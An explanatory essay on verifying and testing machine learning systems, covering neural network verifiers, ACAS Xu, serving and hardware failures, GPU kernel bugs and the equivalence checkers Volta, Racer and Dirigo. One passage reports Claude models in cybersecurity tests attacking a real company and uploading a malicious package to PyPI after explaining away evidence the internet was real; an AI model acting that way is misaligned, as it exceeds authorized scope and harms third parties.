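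These networks are all far smaller than deployed systems. A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 700 times the size of VGG-16 and more than a million times the size of the competition's transformers. Verifying a network also takes more memory than running it. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a network with about 4 gigabytes of weights needed almost 27 gigabytes during verification. They reduced peak memory by more than a third on some networks by spreading the weights over two GPUs, but once the verifier started splitting cases, the adjustable slopes took up more space than the weights. The premise about scale therefore holds for current language models, and the premise about specifications would remain even if someone solved the memory problem.

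Developers can still sample a large model's behavior and draw statistical conclusions. If 3,000 prompts chosen at random produce no harmful reply, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful replies is below 0.1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for bounds of this general kind on very rare failures, and criticizes earlier work for giving estimates with no guarantee of their accuracy. Unlike a proof, a statistical bound has some chance of being wrong. It also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample, so it doesn't cover prompts that an attacker picks deliberately. A proof of local robustness does cover an attacker's choices within its region, because it holds for every input there.

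### Small networks in control systems

The situation is different for small networks that control machines. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and sorts their methods into eight groups. Two of these, shielding and control barrier functions, are ways of keeping a robot, vehicle or other controlled system out of dangerous states. Several other studies deal with image-processing networks. The review lists large models and limited real-world validation among the persistent gaps, and mentions language models as a subject for future research.

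The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right).

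Here people can write specifications, because every input is a physical quantity and the table already defines good advice. For example, if another aircraft is close and directly ahead, the network must never advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved one property of this kind for 42 networks in less than eight hours of computing. Another, about distant and slower aircraft, took four and a half days for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault somewhere between the simulated cases. (Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not watertight either.)

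By 2026 these problems had become routine. VNN-COMP includes all ten original properties as a set of 186 problems, and three tools solved them all within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of the competition's other control problems cover much more than the neighborhood of one input. One set of 12 networks with a few thousand parameters has safety conditions that must hold for every state the controlled system can be in, and again three tools solved them all. For controllers like these, the premises about specifications and scale are both false.

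Writing the specifications still took some care. One of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but people later judged the behavior acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advice. For another property, Reluplex found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Signs of that problem had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

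These proofs cover only the advice and don't establish that the aircraft will stay apart. Katz and colleagues left that as a next step and suggested combining their method with existing work on regions of the sky where a collision cannot occur.

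## Failures in pipelines and what tests miss

The objection's last premise is that most failures arise in parts of a pipeline that people can't verify, and that ordinary tests already catch the failures in the parts they can. The published record of failures is patchy but good enough to check both claims.

### Code, hardware and learned behavior

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs in the software that serves the models. One was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in load balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another was a misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's machine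 learning chips. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so a question in English might get a reply containing Thai characters.

The remaining bug was in the XLA compiler. To choose the next token, Anthropic's serving code used a fast approximate operation to find the most probable candidates. The operation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable candidate. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the problem that made it necessary, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the approximate one, and on whether debugging tools were switched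 on.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Yet all three failures came from code or configuration, and at least two broke rules that can each be stated in one sentence: short requests go to standard servers, and the list of top candidates includes the most probable one. Proving the second rule for compiled code would still have required reasoning about a very large compiler.

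Large training runs, however, mostly stop because of hardware faults. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list 678 unexpected interruptions in a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Of these, 78% were hardware-related, including 155 caused by faults in GPU memory. Only 48, or 7%, were recorded as software bugs. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. A verified kernel would still stop when a memory chip failed.

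Faulty hardware can also return a wrong number without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Another 37 of Meta's interruptions involved this or other numerical errors. Engineers traced them to seven machines in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an estimate from Google that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Proofs about code don't help here because they hold only if the chip carries out its instructions correctly.

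Code causes some kinds of crash more often than infrastructure does. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, looked for the root causes of three common symptoms in a month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs, but the engineers' own code caused 41 of 62 crashes in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to touch. One source of these memory errors is kernels that mishandle sequences of varying length.

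Counts of interruptions also leave out code that computes the wrong thing without stopping. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that Amazon runs before its teams start training a newly released model. In September and October 2026, the checks found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning the run continued and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, kept falling.

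One of the silent problems affected OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The code that loaded the model swapped the rows and columns of some of its matrices, which still had the right shape because they were square. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. Another problem kept GLM-5.3-Flash from being trained on the token that ends a reply, so it didn't learn when to stop.

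Meta counted every stop in one job, while Amazon counted distinct problems, so their figures can't show whether code or hardware does more damage overall. The figures do suggest that the premise is right for failures that stop a large run, but much weaker for runs that finish with the wrong result.

Other failures come from what a model has learned. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was instructed to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and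 15 real systems installed it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents known to the company at the time as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, the company had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that the internet was real and pursued their task recklessly. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with edits that made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

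Formal methods could plausibly have helped isolate the test network, but not control the models' conduct. This is an inference from the two accounts, not Anthropic's claim. A tool can check that no machine in a test can reach an outside address, because that is a precise property of the network's configuration. Proving that a model attacks only systems whose owners have agreed would require formal definitions of attacking and agreeing, and the neural network is far too large for today's verifiers. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but regards it as only one of several necessary layers of defense.

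Finding the open connection probably didn't require a proof either, since someone could have tried to load a web page from the test machine. Anthropic says that carefully validating the internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Many failures in code also involve a precise property that a simple test could have checked, but nobody had run the test.

### Bugs in released kernels

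Kernels are a harder case for the premise because their developers do test them, usually by differential testing against a trusted implementation such as PyTorch's. Vu and Tan examined 2,408 kernels from 41 code collections with Racer, their equivalence checker, and found 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unreported. Developers have since fixed 29, and maintainers or independent contributors have confirmed another 12.

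Vu and Tan sorted the bugs by the main reason a test could miss them. Seven appear only at input values that random tests hardly ever produce. For example, the hardshrink function with a threshold of 0.5 should replace every number from −0.5 to 0.5 with zero and leave other numbers unchanged. The version in the attorch library returns 0.5 when the input is exactly 0.5. It is correct at 0.499 and 0.501, so a random test is very unlikely to catch the bug.

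Eleven bugs depend on something that tests don't vary, such as what the memory contained before the kernel ran. In one kernel from the Triton-distributed library, each thread block adds its partial sum to a memory cell that was never set to zero. If the cell still holds a 3 from an earlier computation, the total is 3 too high. The cell often happens to contain zero during testing, and then the result is correct.

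In six cases, the kernel writes outside its output. A kernel in the flash-linear-attention library works on blocks of 4,096 numbers. When the output has room for only 64, it fills those in correctly, then writes 4,032 more numbers into whatever memory comes next. A test that compares only the output passes. Another six bugs produce errors smaller than the tolerance that tests allow for rounding.

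Of the other 52, 40 are mistakes that a comparison with an independent reference would expose if someone ran it in the right configuration. In attorch's attention kernel, for instance, every attention head uses the data for head 0. Existing tests miss these bugs because they skip the relevant case, leave out a comparison, or share the faulty logic. The remaining 12 are seven reads outside allocated memory, four data races, and one stray write into padding.

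These figures don't measure how often tests miss bugs, because the sample excludes any bug that a test caught before release. FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels, accounts for 25 of the bugs, while vLLM accounts for two, both already known. Heavily used serving kernels may have fewer bugs than the total suggests, although the comparison also depends on how many kernels came from each library.

### Tolerances that are too loose or too strict

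One of the FlagGems bugs shows how a wrong formula can hide below the tolerance. Instance normalization rescales each channel of an image by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. To avoid dividing by zero, the kernel adds a small constant ε to the variance v, and it stores the result as $r = 1/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$. Later it has to recover v to update a running average of the variance, which the network can use after training. Since

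$$\frac{1}{r^2} = v + \varepsilon,$$

it should subtract ε to get v back. The FlagGems kernel adds ε instead and gets v + 2ε.

Suppose ε is 0.00001. If v is 1, the kernel gets 1.00002, and the error is negligible. If v is also 0.00001, the kernel gets 0.00003, which is three times the correct value. A network that later normalized this channel with the running average would divide by $\sqrt{0.00004}$ instead of $\sqrt{0.00002}$, and its outputs would be about 29% too small.

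The absolute error is 0.00002 in both cases, so a test that allows differences of up to 0.0001 would accept the kernel even if the tester tried a channel with a tiny variance.

Vu and Tan warn that such an error can compound over millions of training steps and eventually make training fail. That seems unlikely for this bug, because if every value that enters a running average is 2ε too high, the average ends up 2ε too high and stays there. The damage depends on whether the network has channels with a variance near ε.

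The same problem affects KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks for measuring how well language models write GPU kernels. One task is to apply softmax to each row of a matrix. The outputs in a row add up to one, and KernelBench uses rows of 393,216 numbers, so a typical correct output is about 0.0000025. The tolerance is 0.0001, roughly forty times as large.

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found several incorrect softmax kernels that pass the tests. One lacks a necessary barrier, one skips half of the outputs, and one stores every value one place too far to the right. A kernel that fills the whole output with zeros also passes. The test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and e, and each row's exponentials add up to at least 393,216. No correct output can therefore exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007, so zero is always within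 the tolerance.

On a smaller matrix, both the correct outputs and the errors are larger. The kernel that skips outputs and the one that shifts them have errors above 0.0006, so a test with the same tolerance would catch both.

KernelBench can also reject a kernel that computes the right function. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix multiplication kernel for a task that multiplies a matrix by a vector, and its result differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5. Each output is a sum of about a million products. Computers round after every addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. The textbook kernel adds from left to right, but PyTorch doesn't. When Martínez and Sorensen switched to Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error and corrects for it, the difference fell to about 0.03.

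They treat the rejection as a false alarm because the kernel implements the right formula. But in their experiment, the carefully computed sum nearly agreed with PyTorch's, so the textbook kernel was probably the less accurate of the two. The warning would therefore have been useful to someone who needed accurate sums.

Five matrix multiplication kernels written in Triton failed for a related reason. On recent NVIDIA chips, Triton by default shortens the fractional part of each 32-bit input from 23 bits to 10 before multiplying, to run faster. All five kernels failed with a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed with 0.001. They also passed with 0.0001 when Triton was set to full precision. A single tolerance for every task can't distinguish a deliberate choice like this from a mistake.

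### How far better tests can go

Much of this is an argument for more thorough testing. Martínez and Sorensen agree that varying a benchmark's shapes, random seeds and input ranges would help. But they doubt that any practical set of tests could cover all the combinations, and they point out that a malicious author could write a kernel that computes softmax correctly except when a secret value appears in the input. Random tests would almost certainly never try that value.

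Better tests work well for catching honest mistakes. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) assembled 15 correct kernels and nine with deliberate errors of a kind that language models make, such as a forgotten square root. A typical benchmark test, with one fixed shape and a loose tolerance, accepted the faulty kernels. Sarkar's test compares each kernel with a 64-bit reference on many shapes, including awkward ones such as rows of length 1, 3 or 1,025, and uses a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. It rejected all nine faulty kernels and none of the correct ones.

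One faulty softmax kernel passed all ten tests on regular shapes but failed six of ten on awkward ones, because its error only shows when a row doesn't fill a whole block. Sarkar planted these errors himself, so a perfect score on nine kernels is weak evidence about errors that nobody thought to plant.

A much larger audit used kernels that language models had actually written. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) took 2,638 Triton kernels from a public collection of training examples for kernel-writing models. The system that produced the collection had already accepted them. The audit ran stricter tests but, despite the word "verifier" in the title, proved nothing about the kernels. Some of the tests need no tolerance. For example, a kernel should give exactly the same output five times in a row, and it should pass on infinity and NaN ("not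 a number", the value that a computer stores for a calculation such as 0/0) just as the PyTorch original does.

By these tests, 1,043 of the kernels (39.5%) were broken regardless of the tolerance chosen. Of these, 868 failed the test of special values, typically because they returned an ordinary number where PyTorch returns NaN or infinity. Without that test, the total would fall to 229 kernels (8.7%).

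The fairness of the larger figure depends on what the kernels were for. Shah and Shrestha argue that each one was meant to replace a specific PyTorch operation, so it should treat special values the same way. A programmer who never expected a NaN might disagree, but a NaN is often the first sign that a training run has gone wrong, and a kernel that quietly turns it into an ordinary number removes that warning. At Meta, some of the interruptions from numerical errors began with a NaN. The 8.7% figure is probably best read as the share of kernels that almost anyone would call broken, and 39.5% as the share that can't safely replace the original operation.

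Some of the failures are hard to defend. One matrix multiplication kernel ran four times as fast as the original because it returned the same memory on every call, so a later result could overwrite an earlier one. A normalization kernel returned NaN for an input of one million, an ordinary number.

Shah and Shrestha also ran KernelBench's standard test on the same kernels. It accepted 1,487 kernels that their full set of tests rejected, and rejected only 14 that the full set accepted. They examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be plainly broken. Eight had real errors that might matter, depending on the tolerance, and seven were outside the audit's scope. They chose the sample to cover every type of failure, so these proportions don't carry over to all 1,487.

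The auditors found milder problems in a second collection, 213 CUDA kernels from the company Sakana AI. Excluding failures related to number formats, 20.2% of them failed. Most of the failing kernels couldn't handle shapes other than the one they were written for, and only one gave wrong values in the tests that kept the original shape.

The audit makes it hard to argue that the usual tests already catch kernel bugs. It is also good evidence for critics of formal methods, because it found hundreds of faulty kernels without using proofs.

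To estimate the limits of testing, Vu and Tan judged which of their 82 bugs an ideal differential tester would find. This tester would have an independent reference, be given the configuration that triggers each bug, and try every possible input, but it would compare outputs within a tolerance. They also ran NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, a tool that checks a running kernel for improper memory use.

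| Why tests can miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal tester | compute-sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input value rarely sampled | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Implicit input, such as old memory contents | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Write outside the checked output | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Error below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 |

Nobody could build the ideal tester, but it would find most of its 47 bugs even without trying every input. Forty of them are in the "other" group, where finding a bug mainly requires an independent reference and the right configuration. The comparison also favors Racer, since the set contains only bugs that Racer found. A set of bugs found by testers might well include some that Racer would miss.

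The two methods also complement each other. Compute-sanitizer caught at least 14 bugs that the ideal tester would miss, including all seven reads outside allocated memory. Together, the two methods would catch at least 61 of the 82.

Simple tricks would expose some of the remaining 21 bugs. Wen and colleagues' checks fill a model's parameters with NaN before loading it, so that any parameter the loading code skips is easy to spot. A tester could also fill a kernel's output memory with NaN to expose a sum that starts from old contents, or put known values after the output and check whether the kernel has overwritten them. Vu and Tan say that their assessment doesn't rule out other tests that could catch these bugs.

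Errors below the tolerance are harder to catch because a tester has to know how much error rounding alone can cause. Shah and Shrestha calculate their tolerances from the number of additions instead of picking a round figure. This might expose the instance normalization bug in some cases. Near 1, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, so an error of 0.00002 is large unless the variance comes from a very long sum.

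The four data races are even harder to catch by testing, because a kernel can give the right answer on every input a tester tries and later give the wrong answer on one of those same inputs. Compute-sanitizer reported none of the four. Its race detector did flag the softmax kernel with the missing barrier when Martínez and Sorensen tried it, but it only checks for races in shared memory.

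## Proving that two kernels compute the same function

A programmer who speeds up a softmax kernel starts from a slower version, usually PyTorch's, and wants the same outputs sooner. If the slower version is correct, it can serve as the specification, so the premise that there is no specification mostly fails for kernels.

Size also causes less trouble, because programmers usually fix a fast kernel's array sizes in advance. What each thread does depends on those sizes and its own position, not on the numbers in the arrays. A typical example is causal masking, which stops a language model from using later tokens. The kernel skips any entry whose column number is larger than its row number, so a verifier can determine which entries are skipped without any data. It can resolve the other branches and loops in the same way, until each thread is a plain list of instructions and each output is one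 formula.

The formulas may still contain a ReLU or a maximum whose result depends on the data. A network verifier has to consider whether each ReLU is on or off, because it needs bounds on the output. An equivalence checker can often avoid these $2^n$ cases, because if both kernels apply ReLU to the same expression, their results match whether it is on or off.

Some kernels don't fit this pattern. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of kernels that pick the few largest values in a list. Mixture-of-experts models use these kernels to choose which parts of the network process each token. The result of every comparison affects what the kernel does next, so no fixed list of instructions describes it.

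### Volta: one schedule that stands for all

Driscoll and colleagues presented their verifier, Volta, at the programming languages conference OOPSLA in October 2026. A user gives it the PTX code of two kernels, the number of blocks and threads, and the locations and sizes of the input and output arrays. As it runs, Volta checks that the kernels meet its restrictions, and it stops with an error if a kernel branches on a number from the data or uses such a number to compute a memory address.

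A simple softmax kernel might run four threads on four numbers. Thread i computes $e^{x_i}$ and stores it in shared memory. The threads wait at a barrier, and then each one adds up all four stored values and divides its own value by the total. Volta runs this kernel on formulas instead of numbers. It runs each thread in turn up to the barrier, starting with thread 0, and lets them continue once all four have arrived.

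During the run, Volta records which threads have read or written each memory cell and which other threads have not synchronized with them since. If the programmer forgot the barrier, thread 0 would read the cell meant for $e^{x_1}$ before thread 1 had filled it. Volta would record this read, and when it later ran thread 1 and reached the write, it would report a data race because no barrier separates the two.

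A real GPU can interleave the threads in a huge number of ways. Even two threads with ten instructions each can run in 184,756 different orders, and Volta tries only one. A result called confluence justifies this. If two runs start from the same state and diverge, they can always continue to a common state (which may be a reported race).

Confluence holds because most neighboring steps can run in either order with the same result. If thread 0 adds two numbers in its own registers while thread 1 writes to shared memory, the order makes no difference. Order can matter when both threads access the same cell and at least one of them writes to it, but if no barrier separates the two accesses, that is a race, and Volta reports it. Any complete run without a race therefore ends with the same formulas as any other. Similarly, if one order leaves the threads waiting for each other forever, every order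 does.

Driscoll and colleagues proved confluence in Agda, including the many cases in which a barrier applies to only some threads. They also proved on paper that every race Volta reports is real, meaning that two possible runs perform the conflicting accesses in opposite orders. These proofs concern a small language modeled on PTX, so Volta's Rust implementation could still have bugs.

### Two ways to compute softmax

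FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention, relies on a different softmax algorithm. Called online softmax, it reads the numbers one at a time and keeps two values, the largest number so far and a running total:

```
largest = -infinity
total = 0
for each x:
    new = max(largest, x)
    total = total * exp(largest - new) + exp(x - new)
    largest = new
```

Whenever the algorithm reaches a larger number, it rescales the old total to match the new largest. Each output is then exp(x − largest) divided by the final total.

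For the inputs 0 and ln 3, the simple kernel computes $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{\ln 3} = 3$, adds them to get 4, and returns 1/4 and 3/4. Online softmax has a total of 1 after the first number. The second number is larger, so the algorithm multiplies the old total by $e^{0 - \ln 3} = 1/3$ and adds 1, which gives 4/3. The outputs are (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4 and 1/(4/3) = 3/4, as before.

This is a test of one input. To cover all inputs, Volta compares the formulas. With two numbers and M for the larger one, the first outputs of the two kernels are

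$$\frac{e^{x_0}}{e^{x_0}+e^{x_1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{x_0-M}}{e^{x_0-M}+e^{x_1-M}}.$$

A person would multiply the top and bottom of the second fraction by $e^M$ and be done. One general way to compare two fractions is to multiply each numerator by the other denominator and subtract:

$$e^{x_0}\left(e^{x_0-M}+e^{x_1-M}\right) - e^{x_0-M}\left(e^{x_0}+e^{x_1}\right) = (1-1)\,e^{2x_0-M} + (1-1)\,e^{x_0+x_1-M} = 0.$$

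Every term cancels, whichever number M stands for, so the checker doesn't need to consider which input is larger.

If some terms had not canceled, a checker would have to know whether they could still add up to zero in some less obvious way. Driscoll and colleagues proved that they can't, for sums of the form

$$p_1 e^{h_1} + p_2 e^{h_2} + \dots + p_m e^{h_m},$$

where every p and h is a polynomial in the inputs. They first move any constant out of an exponent (for instance, $e^{x+2}$ becomes $e^2 \cdot e^x$) and combine terms with equal exponents. The sum is then zero for all inputs only if every p is zero.

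With a single input x, the proof compares growth rates. As x increases, one of the exponentials outgrows the others. Dividing the sum by that exponential makes the other terms shrink toward zero, so the polynomial multiplying it must also shrink toward zero, which only the zero polynomial does. Removing this term and repeating the argument shows that the remaining polynomials are zero too. For several inputs, the proof restricts them to a random line through the origin, which leaves one variable. Volta can therefore settle such questions by expanding the formulas and checking the coefficients. The theorem doesn't cover formulas with a maximum or with one softmax inside another, although Volta can handle some of them.

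A general-purpose solver has more difficulty than Volta. Driscoll and colleagues gave Z3, a popular SMT solver, the formula for one output of three FlashAttention kernels, and it returned "unknown" after three seconds. When they added the rule $e^x e^y = e^{x+y}$, it ran for more than five minutes and still returned "unknown". Volta took about 6.4 seconds for the first output. When it checked all the outputs together, it could reuse work, and a typical output took 0.09 seconds.

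### Volta's results and its blind spot

Volta finished every comparison in less than three minutes on one processor thread. Boehm's tutorial on matrix multiplication has seven kernels, which range from 1% to 95% of the speed of NVIDIA's library. Volta proved each of them equivalent to the first in about two minutes. The FlashAttention kernels took a little longer. Some use tensor cores, special circuits that multiply small matrices, and Volta still proved them equivalent to a single-threaded attention kernel.

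Volta rejected the last three of seven kernels in an NVIDIA tutorial on adding up a list of numbers. These kernels leave out some barriers because the 32 threads of a warp used to run in step. NVIDIA has since dropped that guarantee, so code copied from them is no longer safe. Volta also detected known races in five kernels from OpenMM, a molecular simulation package, and Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training library. It found none in the fixed versions.

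Language models wrote some of the other kernels. After 13 rounds of optimization, a model had produced a convolution kernel that ran at about 180% of PyTorch's speed, and Volta proved the kernel equivalent to a simple reference in 46 seconds. Driscoll and colleagues also noticed that a GPU may not raise an error when a kernel reads outside an array. For example, if 64 threads each read one entry of a shared array with only 48 entries, the last 16 reads are out of bounds. On three recent generations of NVIDIA chips, those reads returned zeros, and compute-sanitizer could miss them. Volta reports them, which is useful because a future chip may behave differently.

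Volta's main weakness is that it compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. In the earlier matrix multiplication kernel, with 1,000 rows and columns and blocks 32 threads wide, all the surplus threads belong to blocks along the far edges. If the programmer left out the `if` line that keeps them idle, the first block would still be correct, so Volta would wrongly report that the kernels match. Users could check more blocks in parallel, but Driscoll and colleagues warn that this might take too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

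### Racer: three verdicts and a wrong pairing

Vu and Tan built Racer to find bugs in production code, so it executes every block. It can also handle programs that launch several kernels in a row. Racer returns "equivalent" if it proves every output cell equal, "inequivalent" if it finds an input on which some cell differs, and "unknown" if it does neither.

Vu and Tan illustrate the method with rotary embedding, which gives a language model each token's position in the text. The kernel groups the numbers that represent a token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. vLLM has a setting to choose between two pairing conventions. For four numbers, the GPT-J convention pairs neighbors, $x_0$ with $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $x_3$, while the NeoX convention pairs $x_0$ with $x_2$ and $x_1$ with $x_3$. vLLM once used the NeoX kernel for GPT-J models.

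Let $c_0$ and $s_0$ be the cosine and sine of the first angle. The first output should have been $c_0x_0 - s_0x_1$, but the kernel computed $c_0x_0 - s_0x_2$. Subtracting the correct formula from the kernel's gives

$$(c_0x_0 - s_0x_2) - (c_0x_0 - s_0x_1) = s_0(x_1 - x_2).$$

With $s_0 = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the difference is 1, so the kernels compute different functions. Racer returns this assignment as a counterexample.

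A random test against the right reference would easily catch this bug, and vLLM's developers already knew about it. Exact formulas are more valuable for a bug like the one in FlagGems' instance normalization, where the kernel gets v + 2ε instead of v. The difference of 2ε is nonzero however small ε is, and an exact comparison has no tolerance that would let it pass.

Racer first uses SymPy, an algebra library, to try to simplify the difference between the two kernels' formulas to zero. If that fails, Racer substitutes specific fractions for the inputs and calculates the difference without rounding. Square roots and exponentials rarely come out as fractions, so for these it computes a lower and an upper bound. A result other than zero, or a range that excludes zero, proves the kernels different. A result of zero doesn't prove that they are the same, because different formulas can agree at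 one point.

If the question is still open, Racer uses Z3 to look for unusual inputs, such as x = 0.5, where x ≥ 0.5 and x > 0.5 give different answers. It then confirms any candidate by calculating the difference exactly.

Racer found 82 bugs, 35 of which showed up as data races or improper memory use. The extra steps exposed most of the other 47. SymPy alone exposed one, substituting numbers exposed 36 more, and Z3 exposed another four. In the last six cases the verdict was "unknown", and Vu and Tan found the bugs by reading the code next to the unresolved formulas.

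### Reusing a proof for thousands of outputs

Proving every output cell separately would take too long. Vu and Tan report that a basic version of the method ran out of its 600 seconds on a softmax of only 4 rows and 64 columns. But the cells of an output usually follow the same pattern. In a product of two 2-by-2 matrices, for example, two of the cells are

$$C_{00} = a_{00}b_{00} + a_{01}b_{10} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{11} = a_{10}b_{01} + a_{11}b_{11}.$$

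Replacing row 0 of the first matrix with row 1, and column 0 of the second with column 1, turns the first formula into the second. If the same replacement works for the formulas from the other kernel, a proof for $C_{00}$ also holds for $C_{11}$. Racer guesses the replacement from the inputs that each cell uses, then checks that it makes both pairs of formulas match. A wrong guess wastes some time but can't produce a false proof.

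For one linear attention kernel, Racer used 16 proofs to cover 8,192 output cells and finished in 71 seconds. A version that proved each cell separately hadn't finished after 600 seconds. On 40 kernels that Racer proved equivalent, reusing proofs cut the average time from 14.5 seconds to 6. Racer still has to execute every thread, so reusing proofs can't reduce the time much further. When Vu and Tan made one dimension of each array four times as large, running the kernels symbolically took about 28 seconds on average, while deciding equality took about 2.

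### Results on production kernels

Vu and Tan usually tried each of their 2,408 kernels with several launch configurations, which fix details such as the number of threads and the array sizes.

| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent in at least one configuration, with no sign of a bug | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug | 197 | 8.2% |
| No decision in time | 14 | 0.6% |
| Refused | 499 | 20.7% |

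The refused kernels include some with unsupported instructions and some with branches or memory addresses that depend on the data. The possible bugs include 23 kernels with an "unknown" verdict, which may be correct. Vu and Tan found their 82 bugs by reviewing such candidates, but they counted distinct bugs rather than faulty kernels, so the figures don't give a false alarm rate.

Each of the 1,698 proofs covers only the configurations and outputs that Racer checked. The flash-linear-attention kernel that writes past the end of its output does so only when the length isn't a multiple of 4,096, so a proof for 4,096 numbers wouldn't rule out the error for 64. Someone who needs several sizes has to run the check for each one, although this usually takes seconds.

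The proofs also depend on what each kernel is compared against. Some kernels had an independent implementation to match, and for others a language model drafted a simple one under Vu and Tan's direction. In the remaining comparisons, Racer checked a kernel against itself in a different configuration. This can reveal code that breaks at certain settings, but it will miss a formula that is wrong in the same way in both configurations.

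Like Volta, Racer treats the numbers as exact real numbers. It even replaces the compiler's approximation of a logarithm with the true logarithm, because SymPy couldn't handle the original instructions. Kernels proved equivalent this way can therefore produce different outputs when the arithmetic is rounded. For the inputs 0 and 100, the simple softmax kernel returns NaN in 32-bit arithmetic, because $e^{100}$ is too large to store, while online softmax works.

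Volta detected only nine of Racer's 82 bugs. In 41 cases it stopped at an unsupported instruction, such as atomic addition, which lets several threads add to the same cell without losing an update. It also doesn't support square roots, which normalization kernels need. Four comparisons involved programs with more than one launch, and in three others the kernels divided the work differently. For example, the first block of one FlagGems kernel writes four output cells, while the reference spreads those cells over four blocks. Volta compares only the first block of each kernel, so it couldn't check three of the cells.

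A list of what Racer found naturally favors Racer. Driscoll and colleagues describe Volta as a proof of concept and put much of their effort into the theory behind it. Vu and Tan give no comparable machine-checked proof for how Racer schedules threads. But Racer's wider coverage matters more to someone with a library of kernels to check.

### One output at a time, for every input

*The Output-Space Hypothesis*, from September 2026, takes another approach to finding bugs, using a tool called Dirigo. While an ordinary test compares every output for one input, Dirigo picks one output cell and uses an SMT solver to search for any input that would make the two programs disagree there. It repeats this for other cells until its time runs out.

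The hope is that even a bug triggered only by very unusual inputs will affect most of the output. One kernel written by a language model was supposed to add 64 numbers and apply GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that maps very negative numbers to nearly zero. A loop stopped one step too early, so the kernel added only 32 numbers. The benchmark's random inputs always produced clearly negative sums. If the correct sum is −8 and the faulty one is −4, GELU maps both to nearly zero, which hides the mistake. In a simulation of 400,000 output cells, the outputs of the correct and faulty programs never differed by more than 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. With positive sums of 8 and 4, the outputs would be about 8 and 4. The solver can choose such inputs, so it can expose the bug at any output cell.

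The kernel in this example launches about two million threads, too many to run one by one, so Dirigo starts with a single symbolic thread whose position is unknown and splits it in two only when the code treats some positions differently. The typical kernel needed three such threads. Unlike Volta and Racer, Dirigo can also compare a whole PyTorch program with a version that mixes PyTorch operations and custom kernels.

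Dirigo ran on 6,988 programs from Sakana AI's public collection, all written by language models and accepted by KernelBench's standard test. It found bugs in 600 of them and reported 97% of those within two minutes. In 374 programs, the kernel broke a rule of GPU programming, for example through a data race. The other 226 computed a wrong result, and running the real programs on the solver's input confirmed the difference in each case. Compute-sanitizer reported problems in only three of those 226. Because the collection contains many near-copies, the 600 programs represent fewer than 600 separate mistakes.

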